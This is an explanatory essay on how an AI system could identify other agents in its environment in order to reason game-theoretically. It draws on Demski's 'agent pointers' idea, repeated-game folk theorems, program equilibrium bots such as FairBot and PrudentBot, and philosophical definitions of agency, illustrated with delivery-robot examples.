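# Agent pointers: how an AI system could identify the other agents around it, and what counts as an agent

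## What an agent pointer is, and why game theory assumes one

An agent pointer is whatever a system uses internally to identify another agent in its environment, so that it can reason about that agent as a player in a game. The term comes from Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who works on decision theory. Game theory uses mathematics to study situations in which one decision-maker's best choice depends on what others choose, and its results assume a list of those decision-makers. An economist modeling a price war can write the list herself because she knows which firms are in the market. An AI system operating in a street or on a computer network has no such list, so it has to work out from sensor readings and messages which parts of its surroundings are decision-makers.

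Suppose a delivery robot on a city pavement meets a pedestrian, an automatic door, another firm's delivery robot, and several robots that a third firm steers from one central controller. All of them move and react when the robot comes near. It makes sense for the robot to give way to the other firm's robot, which may return the favour, but not to the door. With the third firm's fleet, the robot would also need to know that it is dealing with one decision-maker that has several bodies.

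### Games and their players

A game in normal form, which textbooks also call a strategic game, has three components:

- a set of players, N = {1, …, n};
- for each player i, a set Aᵢ of the actions open to that player;
- for each player i, a payoff function uᵢ, which assigns a number to every combination of actions, higher numbers standing for outcomes that player i prefers.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions, one for each player, in which no player could raise its payoff by changing only its own action.

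The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two robots from different firms meet on a narrow path. Each can cooperate by keeping to its own side, which slows it a little, or defect by driving down the middle. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each robot gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each robot 1, when mutual cooperation would have given each 3.

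This changes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the same two players meet round after round and remember what happened. Each player multiplies a payoff that lies t rounds ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the future matters to them. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in round one and afterwards copies the other player's previous move. Against such a player, steady cooperation earns 3 in every round, steady defection earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, and alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With these payoffs, steady cooperation does at least as well as either alternative when γ is at least 2/3, and two tit-for-tat players are then in Nash equilibrium.

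Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that the pair is not in equilibrium after every possible history. One accidental defection starts a chain of alternating reprisals, and a player who cares enough about the future would do better to forgive the defection than to retaliate. Conitzer and Oesterheld also note that repeated games have many equilibria. For example, two players who always defect are in equilibrium. Game theorists call the question of which equilibrium to play the equilibrium selection problem.

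Nothing in this formalism produces the set of players, N. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A course in game theory*, treat the player as the basic entity of every game-theoretic model, where a player may be an individual or a group that makes a decision. They sort models into kinds only after fixing the set of players, and they leave it to another book to explain how to fit an abstract model to a real situation. The theorems, including results about repeated play, also assume a set of players. For example, Nash's existence theorem shows that any game with finitely many players and finitely many actions has an equilibrium if players may randomise.

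Changing only the set of players can reverse game theory's advice. Suppose the payoffs stay as in the table and the row player is the delivery robot. If the other machine makes its own choices in pursuit of its own goals, there are two players, and both defect in a single meeting. If the other machine is a device, meaning a system whose behaviour is better described by a fixed input-output rule than by a goal, and its rule is always to keep to its side, then the robot is the only player. It earns 5 rather than 3 by defecting, and defecting never brings reprisal, however often they meet. If one controller steers both machines and wants the highest total payoff, the controller is the only player. It chooses among the four cells of the table, whose totals are 6, 5, 5 and 2, and has both machines cooperate.

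The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the difference as one between acting on a passive world and acting on a world that tries to anticipate the action. In its example, a traveller must choose between three bridges. One is safe, one is exposed to falling rocks, and one has deadly cobras on it. After watching for a while, the traveller might put the risk at 10 per cent for the rocks and 20 per cent for the cobras, and pick the safe bridge. The választ changes if the traveller is a fugitive and an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank. The pursuer will expect her at the safe bridge, so she should avoid it, but the pursuer can follow that reasoning too, and counting past frequencies can't tell her which bridge to take. Although the cobras are alive and move of their own accord, they are part of the passive world, like the rocks, because they do not hide their habits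 from someone who is studying them.

So we can't identify players by whether they are alive or whether they move. The same entry defines an economic agent as an entity with preferences, so to identify agents we would have to know which entities have preferences.

Human modellers also have some freedom here. Osborne and Rubinstein describe people whose activities, such as fishing, depend on the level of pollution, which depends on what they all do. A theorist of competitive markets has each person take the pollution level as given, while a game theorist has each of them form expectations about what the others will do. Güth (1991), in *Game Theory's Basic Question*, argued that some of the field's most celebrated results rest on different notions of a player, some on "global" players and some on more independent local decision-makers. A model could treat a firm that sells over many years as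 one player with a long plan or as a series of players, one for each year. An economist can try both and compare the predictions with what happens in the market. A robot on a pavement has to choose a model itself, within a second or two.

### Demski's argument

Demski came to the problem through tit-for-tat. In his 2019 post *Pavlov Generalizes*, he asks what it would take to extend such strategies beyond the prisoner's dilemma. He says the system must understand the wider rules of the game, beyond its own payoff in a given round, to know what counts as cooperation. It must also locate the other agents and tell them apart from the environment, infer what they value, settle on cooperative norms that all of them could coordinate on, and check whether the others have followed those norms. He wrote that several of these tasks are hard to do in practice and hard even to define in principle.

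A two-by-two game specifies every item on that list. There is exactly one other player, its moves are labelled "cooperate" and "defect", its payoffs are printed beside one's own, and its last move is visible. The delivery robot is given none of this, so when the other firm's machine stops in front of it, the robot has to work out whether that machine is giving way, blocking its path or out of battery.

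The same post gives an example of what goes wrong when the locating step fails. A rock has "I cooperate" engraved on it, and a strategy that returns cooperation for cooperation will cooperate with it forever. Under the payoffs above, the strategy earns 3 a round when it could earn 5 by defecting, since the rock "cooperates" whatever the other player does. Demski concluded that tit-for-tat makes sense once a player has established that it faces another agent, and some further reasoning has to establish that.

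Demski used the phrase "agent pointers" on 4 August 2021, in a comment under the post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*. The thread was about how to define the goal that a trained AI system pursues internally, which AI safety researchers call its mesa-objective. One participant proposed dividing the world into an agent and an environment, placing the agent in every possible environment, and accepting as its goal whatever fits its behaviour in all of them. Someone objected that reality contains no such division. The proposer asked for counterexamples, and Demski replied that he wasn't sure what a clear one would look like, but that a framework seemed artificial and fragile to him if it relied heavily on a boundary between agent and world.

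One of his two illustrations was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. Because AIXI has a hard boundary around it, it cannot predict its own future actions the way it predicts everything else. It has to plan them explicitly, which requires an arbitrary cut-off on how far ahead it looks.

Demski's other illustration was game theory. He wrote that someone who wants deployed AI systems to cooperate might work on equilibrium selection, looking for principles of rationality that pick out cooperative equilibria where they exist. This kind of work assumes that a game "inherently comes with a pointer to the other agents", so real AI systems would need such pointers to use the results. Building a system that identifies the agents in its environment is a difficult engineering problem. Even if that were solved, the philosophical problem of what counts as an agent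 would remain. He expected attempts on these problems to yield "fairly brittle abstractions with weird failure modes". He preferred Pavlov-like strategies, which repeat what went well and change what went badly, and so require no knowledge of who else is present.

The brittleness could arise even if the delivery robot had a perfect rule for choosing among the equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If its perception system classified the other firm's robot as street furniture, the delivery robot would never apply the rule. If the system classified the automatic door as an agent, the delivery robot would try to reciprocate the door's behaviour. Changing the rule would not fix either error, because both occur in perception.

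The discussion takes up only a few paragraphs in a forum thread and falls well short of a developed theory. Demski defined no terms, proved nothing and ran no experiment. He added that his worry might not apply to the case under discussion, since a developer who controls the training process controls both the agent and its environment during training. In the 2019 post, he called the Pavlov side, which he preferred, "very sketchy" and allowed that tit-for-tat-style reasoning may hold up better in the long run. The proposer in the 2021 thread granted that every boundary is arbitrary but held that one can still draw a useful one, just as a series of rough maps can approach the territory. Demski agreed that it is productive to simplify and then look for where the simplification breaks.

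The observation about games still holds, as the textbooks show, and it fits the research Demski had in mind. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out an agenda for AI that helps people and machines improve their joint welfare. It calls the problem relatively well defined "for any given situation and set of agents". It says a cooperative system must understand other agents' behaviour, preferences and beliefs. In one example, a self-driving car would benefit from knowing whether a fast-walking pedestrian looking at a phone is aware of the car. That question about beliefs is hard, and it arises only after the car has distinguished the pedestrian from objects such as lamp posts. Conitzer and Oesterheld likewise start with two AI agents already in a game together.

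The prediction that any definition of "agent" will turn out brittle has much less support. Demski presented it as his default assumption, and the only way to test it is to look at how actual attempts at a definition have fared.

### The jobs a pointer has to do

Demski lists "locate the other agents" as one item, but it covers several tasks that can fail separately. An agent pointer performs these tasks and also infers values.

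1. Find a candidate. Cameras and range sensors deliver pixels and distances, and the robot has to group these into things worth considering at all. The fleet's controller may be a server in another city, in which case a search through visible objects will never turn it up.
2. Bound it. The robot has to settle what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its surroundings. For the pedestrian, the skin is a fair first guess. For the fleet, the right boundary encloses several machines and the software that steers them.
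3. Judge that it is an agent. The door opens when the robot approaches and the pedestrian steps aside, so a reaction alone does not separate them. Rival definitions of agency put the line in different places.
4. Keep track of it. Tit-for-tat copies what this same player did last time. The other firm's robots may all look alike, and a robot of the fleet that nobody has met before may still answer to the controller that defected yesterday.
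5. Attach goals to it. A payoff function belongs to a particular player, and an error about whose goals a machine serves puts the wrong numbers in the table.

A collision in Los Angeles on 27 December 2024 shows that these jobs are separate in practice. A driverless Waymo taxi was turning right when it hit a Serve Robotics pavement delivery robot. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) reports that, according to a Waymo spokesperson, the car's software had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object. Such classifications affect how the car drives. For example, it takes more care around children and pedestrians. Serve said that a remote supervisor was controlling its robot at the time, as is the company's practice at crossings. The label "inanimate" was true of the robot but did not cover the person making its decisions.

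The label may have made no difference to the outcome. Waymo says the robot paused at the kerb and then drove into the turning lane just as the car arrived, and that the car braked hard and made contact at 4 miles an hour. According to a crash report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the robot was on the crosswalk while the signal showed a steady red hand. But to negotiate the crossing rather than just avoid an obstacle, the car would have needed to know about the supervisor.

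### A different "pointers problem"

Despite its similar name, John Wentworth's 2020 post *The Pointers Problem* concerns a different, though related, problem, which is what human values refer to. People care about things such as trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, but they infer these from light and sound rather than observing them directly. The things they value are therefore variables in their own model of the world. Wentworth asked which features of the real world, if any, correspond to those variables. Some variables may correspond to nothing. For example, a person can sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but an AI system trying to help would have nothing to act on. An AI system can also do harm if it gets the correspondence wrong. If it learns values by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds, it may conclude that they object to mass graves only when the graves appear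 in the news.

Wentworth borrowed the word "pointers" from earlier posts by Demski, whose own follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), treats the subject as a cluster of related questions about how a machine could learn values. In that problem, the pointer is in a human mind and refers to things in the world, whereas an agent pointer is in an AI system and refers to another agent. An assistant with a single known user doesn't need to search for agents but still faces Wentworth's question in full. Two trading programs made by different firms may have to find and track each other without considering human values at all. The two problems overlap in the fifth job on the list when the agent is a person. After the delivery robot identifies the pedestrian as a player, it still has to work out what in the street her preferences are about.

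## Working out what each game-theoretic result needs to know about the other players

Game theorists have several explanations of how self-interested players can come to cooperate, and each assumes a different amount of knowledge about the other players. A robot that can do only some of the five jobs above may therefore still be able to use some of the results.

### Choosing among equilibria

To list the equilibria of a game, a system needs to know who the players are, what each can do and what each wants. Even then, it may do badly. Suppose two delivery robots arrive at opposite ends of a ramp too narrow for both, and each can go or wait.

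| | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| Wait | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |

This game has two equilibria if neither robot randomises. In each, one robot goes, the other waits, and their payoffs add up to 6. Suppose the robots belong to different firms, and both firms want the highest total. One firm trains its fleet to let the robot with the fuller load go first, and the other gives priority to the robot heading uphill. Each rule works within its own fleet. But when a full robot from the first firm comes down the ramp and an empty robot from the second firm comes up, both go and each gets 0. The two robots followed strategies from different equilibria. To avoid this, each robot would have to know the other's rule as well as its payoffs. When the equilibria divide the gains unevenly, choosing between them is also a bargaining problem, and its solution depends on the number of players.

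A similar failure can occur with beliefs, and AI safety researchers call it the prior selection problem. A prior is the probability a player assigns to something before seeing evidence. The standard solution for games with private information assumes that all players start from the same prior, but AI systems from different developers have no particular reason to do so.

Suppose one system threatens to damage another unless it pays. The target would lose 10 from the damage and 4 from paying, so it should pay if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the threatener has bound itself to follow through. The threatener has bound itself, and it made the threat because it assumed the target would put that chance at 60 per cent. But the target puts it at 20 per cent and refuses, so the threatener does the damage, which is the worst outcome for both. If both had used the same estimate,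 there would have been no damage, because at 60 per cent the target would have paid, and at 20 per cent the threatener would have expected a refusal and made no threat.

### Detecting a deviation and tracing it to a player

Cooperation in repeated games depends on the threat of later punishment. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. The folk theorems generalise this, showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it to by acting together against it. To carry out such threats, players must be able to tell that someone has deviated and, in most versions of the theorems, who it was.

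This is easy when everyone sees every move, but often the players see only a noisy result of what they all did. Suppose two firms each have a robot that uses a shared charging bay, and each robot is supposed to clear away packaging before it leaves. The firms see only whether the bay is clean in the evening. It is clean with probability 0.9 if both robots tidy up, and with probability 0.5 if either one shirks. A dirty bay is evidence that a robot shirked, but the firms can't tell which one.

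Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin addressed this kind of case in a 1994 paper with a condition called pairwise identifiability. Each player has a table with one row for each action they might take, and the row lists the probabilities of the public outcomes if everyone else sticks to the plan. In the charging bay, both robots' tables have the rows (0.9, 0.1) for tidying and (0.5, 0.5) for shirking. The rank of a table is the number of rows left after we drop, one at a time, any row that is a weighted sum of the others. A plan is pairwise identifiable for two players if the rank of their combined table equals the sum of their separate ranks minus one. (We subtract one because the row in which nobody deviates appears in both tables.) When the condition holds, no deviation by one player shifts the probabilities in the same way as a deviation by the other.

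In the charging bay each separate rank is 2, so the combined rank would have to be 3. It is only 2, and the condition fails. But suppose the firms can also see where the rubbish lies. The outcomes are now "clean", "rubbish on the left" and "rubbish on the right", with these probabilities:

| | Clean | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tidy | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First robot shirks | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
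| Second robot shirks | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

No row is a weighted sum of the others, so the combined rank is 3 and the condition holds. Neither firm ever sees a robot shirk, and rubbish on the left is sometimes the second robot's fault, but over many evenings the pattern of rubbish depends on which robot is shirking.

Cooperation is more efficient when the firms can tell the robots apart. If they can't, they can only punish both or neither, and because the bay is dirty one evening in ten even when both robots tidy up, they will regularly punish both when neither is at fault. If they can, they can shift the benefit from one robot to the other, for instance by letting the second robot charge first after an evening with rubbish on the left. *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005), a post on an economist's blog, quotes David Pearce's explanation that efficient cooperation needs surplus to pass back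 and forth among the players and not be "thrown away". *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010), from the same blog, states a version of the theorem in which patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium of the single round, provided every combination of unrandomised actions is pairwise identifiable.

The players can meet the full theorem's requirement for telling deviators apart if, for each pair of players, some combination of actions would separate the two. That combination doesn't have to be the plan they want to carry out, because they can mix a little of it into that plan. The economist Songzi Du noticed that the proof of one lemma in the 1994 paper was faulty. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's *Erratum* gives a correct proof and leaves the lemma unchanged.

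Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, relaxed the requirements further. Their players start out uncertain about the payoffs and about how the signals depend on the actions, and a folk theorem still holds under suitable identifiability conditions. However, the model specifies the list of players and assumes that they all see the same signals. Robots on a pavement each have their own cameras, so they may see different signals. Economists call this private monitoring, and Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, treats the difficulty it adds to cooperation as a major topic of its own.

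### Cooperating with anonymous partners

In a large population, a player may never meet the same partner twice, or may not recognise the partner when it does. It then cannot play tit-for-tat, because it does not know what its current partner did last time. Even so, *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) found that a community can sustain cooperation when each member knows only its own experience.

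The mechanism works like a contagion. Everyone cooperates at first, but a player who meets a defection defects against all later partners, and each of those partners then does the same. A player tempted to cheat a stranger knows that the defection will spread through the population and eventually come back to them, even if nobody knows who started it.

The players must also be willing to spread the punishment, but a player who has just been cheated might prefer to keep cooperating to slow the collapse. Northwestern University's *Lecture 16* (2023) explains how Glenn Ellison strengthened Kandori's result in 1994. In each period, an even number of players pair off at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, then all see the same random number. They can use that number to end a wave of punishment together, which keeps the punishment from being harsher than necessary. Ellison showed that sufficiently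 patient players can then sustain cooperation whatever the exact payoffs of the dilemma. He also showed that they can do so without the shared random number, and that the equilibria survive trembles (occasional accidental moves).

Community enforcement needs no agent pointer to any particular individual, so it suits robots that can't tell each other apart. But it assumes that everyone in the pool is a player following the same rule. If the pool contains a device that always defects, and the others mistake it for a player, it will set off new waves of punishment for as long as it stays. So a robot that uses this method still has to distinguish players from devices.

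Kandori's other main result is that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if every player carries a label, such as "in good standing", that the community updates according to fixed rules. A player then needs to read only the partner's current label, although this assumes that partners cannot discard a bad label by taking a new name.

Some models lie between full recognition and anonymity. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe work by Moon and Conitzer (2015) in which news of a defection travels along a social network, so a third player may hear of it from the victim and punish the defector. In experiments, small changes to the parameters could change the largest cooperating group from all the players to none of them.

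### Reading the other player's source code

All of these results require the game to be repeated. In a single prisoner's dilemma, cooperation requires some other link between the two players' choices. In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who each know the other is rational should cooperate, because both will reach the same conclusion. Douglas Hofstadter later called this superrationality. The argument requires each player to know that the other reasons in the same way. Even then, decision theorists dispute whether it is sound, because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

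Computer programs can have a firmer link because one program can read another's code. In a program game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses a move. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. The simplest cooperative example uses a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Several authors found it independently from the 1980s onwards. If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1.

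Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, is enough to make this copy test fail. Two firms that write their software separately would almost never pass it.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced comparing code with searching for proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also be used to express statements about programs.

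It isn't obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, as each is waiting for a proof about the other. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.
2. By the second FairBot's design, if A is provable then B is true. By the first one's design, if B is provable then A is true.
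3. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove step 3, because it follows from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Both FairBots find a proof, and both cooperate.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, assuming that Peano arithmetic proves no falsehoods. It also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. An unlimited search for proofs would never end, but Critch showed that the argument still works when both programs search only for proofs up to a sufficiently large length.

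Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 program εGroundedFairBot uses simulation instead of proofs. With a small probability ε, say 1 per cent, it cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies its move. Two programs that always simulated each other would run forever, but when two copies of εGroundedFairBot play each other, each run has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about 100 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. Against εGroundedFairBot, a program that always defects gets 5 one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.04, when it could have had 3 by cooperating.

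Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that programs of these different designs can also cooperate with each other. For example, one proof-based program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. It can easily prove this about εGroundedFairBot, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move.

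With three players, the simulation method requires each program to simulate two opponents, each of which simulates two more. If each simulation has only a 1 per cent chance of stopping, they multiply faster than they end. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld described to Daniel Filan a remedy he had worked out with Emery Cooper and Vincent Conitzer. Each program passes the same list of random numbers to all its simulations, so they all stop at the same depth. The results are cleanest when the players share one list from the start.

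Being able to read code doesn't determine which equilibrium to play. In program equilibrium, one player can cooperate 60 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, because the first player's program is written to defect if the second player's program is written to get more. With the payoffs used here, the second player averages 1.8, still more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

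The rules of a program game guarantee that each program receives its opponent's actual source code, so they supply the agent pointer. A robot in the street would have to work out which machine the code belonged to and whether that machine was running it. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial. In real contests, people have also relied on cruder signals. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words, and said he thought the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

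| Result | What a system needs to know | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium selection | The player set, everyone's actions and payoffs, and which equilibrium and priors the others use | A record of past play |
| Folk theorem with visible moves | The player set, payoffs, and who did what | The others' source code |
| Folk theorem with public signals | The player set, and signals that separate one player's deviations from another's | Sight of the moves; in Fudenberg and Yamamoto's version, also advance knowledge of the payoffs |
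| Community enforcement by contagion | Its own experience, and that everyone in the pool is a player using the same rule | The partner's identity and who defected first |
| Community enforcement by labels | The partner's current label | The partner's full history |
| Program equilibrium by copy test | The other program's exact code | The other player's goals |
| Program equilibrium by proof | Code that it can prove things about | Identical code |
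| Program equilibrium by simulation | Code that it can run | Identical code and proofs |

### The rock engraved "I cooperate"

Demski's rock is a good test of these methods. In a program game, it corresponds to a program that ignores its input and always returns "cooperate", which Barasz and colleagues call CooperateBot.

Like tit-for-tat, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with the rock, since every simulation of the rock returns "cooperate". *Pavlov Generalizes* describes another strategy, NicerBot, which estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate and cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Since the rock is certain to cooperate, NicerBot cooperates with it too. The copy test defects against the rock, but only because it defects against everything that isn't an exact copy.

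FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because it can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate. This makes it an exception to Demski's claim that proof-based agents naturally cooperate only with other agents and defect against the rock, which does hold for some of them. Barasz and colleagues regarded cooperating with CooperateBot as FairBot's main defect and designed PrudentBot to fix it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass the two tests.

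For the second proof, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot would defect against DefectBot, which means showing that FairBot will never find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. This requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore adds that assumption for this proof only.

Barasz and colleagues also proved that something like the second test is unavoidable within the class of programs they studied. If a program decides only by what it can prove about the opponent's behaviour towards itself, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. It cannot tell the two apart because both provably cooperate with it, and they differ only in how they would treat a player that defects. A delivery robot faces the same problem when a machine gives way to it, since that one observation fits a considerate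 player and a device equally well.

Barasz and colleagues question whether it is a virtue that FairBot doesn't exploit a partner that always cooperates. In their example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus "cooperates", yet nobody would feel obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. They comment that the world does not come with "conveniently labeled 'agents'", and that things on every scale from viruses to governments show signs of pursuing goals. They add that if the virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly, it might make sense to negotiate with it.

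Oesterheld gave Filan a reason to be careful about exploiting rocks. Suppose a designer picks at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, which always cooperates. The second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that meets CooperateBot might be in a simulation that the second program is running to decide how to treat it, so it does better to cooperate. Nobody is likely to run such a test with a water bottle, so whether to exploit something that looks like a rock depends partly on who made it and why.

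Demski's own objection to proof-based cooperation was that an agent using it in effect treats anything with much less processing power than itself as a rock. His argument relies on a decision-theory puzzle called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which a powerful program plays against a much weaker one that is trying to predict it. The powerful program can simulate the weaker one and learn its move before choosing its own. It then treats that move as a fixed fact, like the words on the rock, and defection scores higher against a fixed move. The weaker program can't simulate the powerful one, but it may still be able to predict that the powerful one will reason this way, and so it defects. Both get 1, although the weaker program would have cooperated if it could have expected cooperation in return.

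Demski suggests in a few sentences, without proving it, that proof-based programs can cooperate only with partners of roughly their own ability. Barasz and colleagues report a related limit, though they only outline the proof. Any program in their class that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with certain variants of FairBot if these are slow enough.

### What a wrong classification costs

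We can quantify the two possible mistakes. Suppose the delivery robot will meet another machine repeatedly, with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as before and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. With probability p the other machine is a player using tit-for-tat, and otherwise it is a device that always cooperates. We calculate the average payoff per round by weighting the payoff in round t by 0.9ᵗ, starting at t = 0, and multiplying the total by 0.1, so that a steady payoff of 3 averages 3.

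If the robot plays tit-for-tat, it gets 3 in every round against either kind of machine. If it always defects, it gets 5 in every round against the device, but against the player it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, an average of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Always defecting therefore earns 1.4p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3.6p on average. Treating the other machine as an agent is better only if 3 > 5 − 3.6p, which means p must be greater than 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

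So the robot should assume agency only when it is likely enough, but it doesn't need to be certain. Here, mistaking a device for a player lowers the robot's payoff by 2 per round, and mistaking a player for a device lowers it by 1.6. For other discount factors γ above 1/2, the probability threshold is 1/(2γ), which falls towards 1/2 as γ approaches 1 and is 3/4 when γ is 2/3. The kind of device also matters a great deal. Against a device that always defects, tit-for-tat averages 0.9 and constant defection averages 1, so mistaking the device for a player loses the robot only 0.1 per round.

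The robot can also run a test. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a tit-for-tat player who is unsure about its partner might defect once and see what happens. Suppose the robot defects in the first round, then cooperates in the second while it watches the response. If the other machine retaliated, the robot cooperates from then on. Otherwise, it defects from then on. Against the tit-for-tat player it gets 5, then 0, then 3 in every later round. Against the device it gets 5, then 3, then 5 in every later round.

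| The robot's strategy | Average against the player | Average against the device |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1.4 | 5 |
| Defect once, then decide | 2.93 | 4.82 |

The test beats both fixed strategies whenever p is between about 11 and 96 per cent. At p = 5/9, where the fixed strategies tie at 3, it earns 3.77. In this example, the robot gains more from identifying the other player than from choosing the better fixed strategy.

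The test works well here because a tit-for-tat player forgives after one round. A grim-trigger player would never forgive, and after one test defection the robot could average at most 1.4. On a real pavement, a test defection might also mean driving at someone. In a one-shot program game there are no later rounds to learn from, so a program has to work out how the opponent would respond if the program defected. PrudentBot does this roughly, by checking how the opponent would play against DefectBot.

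### When designers can tell a system who its partner is

One reply is that the designers could simply tell their system who its partner is. Two firms that share a charging bay know about each other, so they can exchange specifications and agree on whose robot goes first on the ramp. They can also agree on how their robots should estimate probabilities in a dispute, which would deal with the prior selection problem. They needn't agree on everything, since a procedure for the encounters that could do the most damage would prevent the worst outcomes.

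Some AI safety researchers object that designers who could coordinate so completely might as well build a single system, leaving no game to play. Others answer that there are good reasons to keep systems separate, for example so that one fault can't disable them all and no one party controls everything. On that view, designers would realistically reach only partial agreements, and a system may know a lot about its partner and still choose a different equilibrium.

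Partial information can help too. Oesterheld imagined a tournament in which each program learns who wrote its opponent. The author's name is evidence about p in the calculation above. An apparent CooperateBot is probably part of some scheme if its author has published on program equilibrium, but if the author is a beginner, it is probably a bad program and it makes sense to defect.

The reply works only if the designers know before deployment which agents their system will meet and are willing to share what they know. Charities that want to coordinate their spending may be willing, but rival trading firms usually aren't, because each would lose by revealing how its program trades. The system also has to recognise its partner when they meet. The delivery robot's maker can describe the other firm's fleet to the robot in advance, but can't describe the pedestrian or a robot from a company that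 enters the market next year.

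## Choosing a definition of agent

The delivery robot needs a criterion for judging whether an unfamiliar machine is an agent, but specialists don't agree on one. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) quotes a popular 1999 textbook on the lack of a universally accepted definition in AI research. It also notes that twenty-five years later, Anthropic and LangChain, two companies that build on language models, still defined the word differently.

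The main proposals disagree about some quite ordinary things. It helps to try them on the same five cases:

- a rock that has rolled into a drainpipe and happens to fit it so well that it stops the water;
- a thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it;
- a trained policy that no longer learns, such as a network that steers a robot and whose developers fixed its parameters before release;
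- a language model with tools, meaning a text-generating model that can also run programs or search the web and read the results;
- a firm.

### Actions caused by beliefs and desires

Philosophers have usually started from human action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the dominant view, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963), is that an agent is a being that can act intentionally. This normally means acting for a reason, which combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. For example, someone wants to see, believes that the switch works the light, and flips it. If this alerts a burglar outside, alerting the burglar is also her action, though she didn't intend it, because it is the same event as flipping the switch, which she did intentionally.

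Davidson gave a causal account of this, which philosophers call the standard theory. A movement is an intentional action if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions caused it in the right way. His main argument was that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose a courier stops at a kerb. She wanted to let a pedestrian cross and also to check an address. Both reasons fit her behaviour, but for Davidson she acted on the one that caused her to stop. The delivery robot faces a similar question when a machine stops in front of it, because the machine may be giving way or out of battery. These cases differ in what caused the stop, so the robot is right to look for the cause, as the standard theory suggests.

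Philosophers have found it hard to say what "in the right way" means. In an example of Davidson's, a climber intends to let go of his rope to be rid of the weight of the man on it. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His intention caused the movement he intended, but he didn't act, because his hand slipped. The Encyclopedia entry calls such deviant causal chains the most serious problem for the theory.

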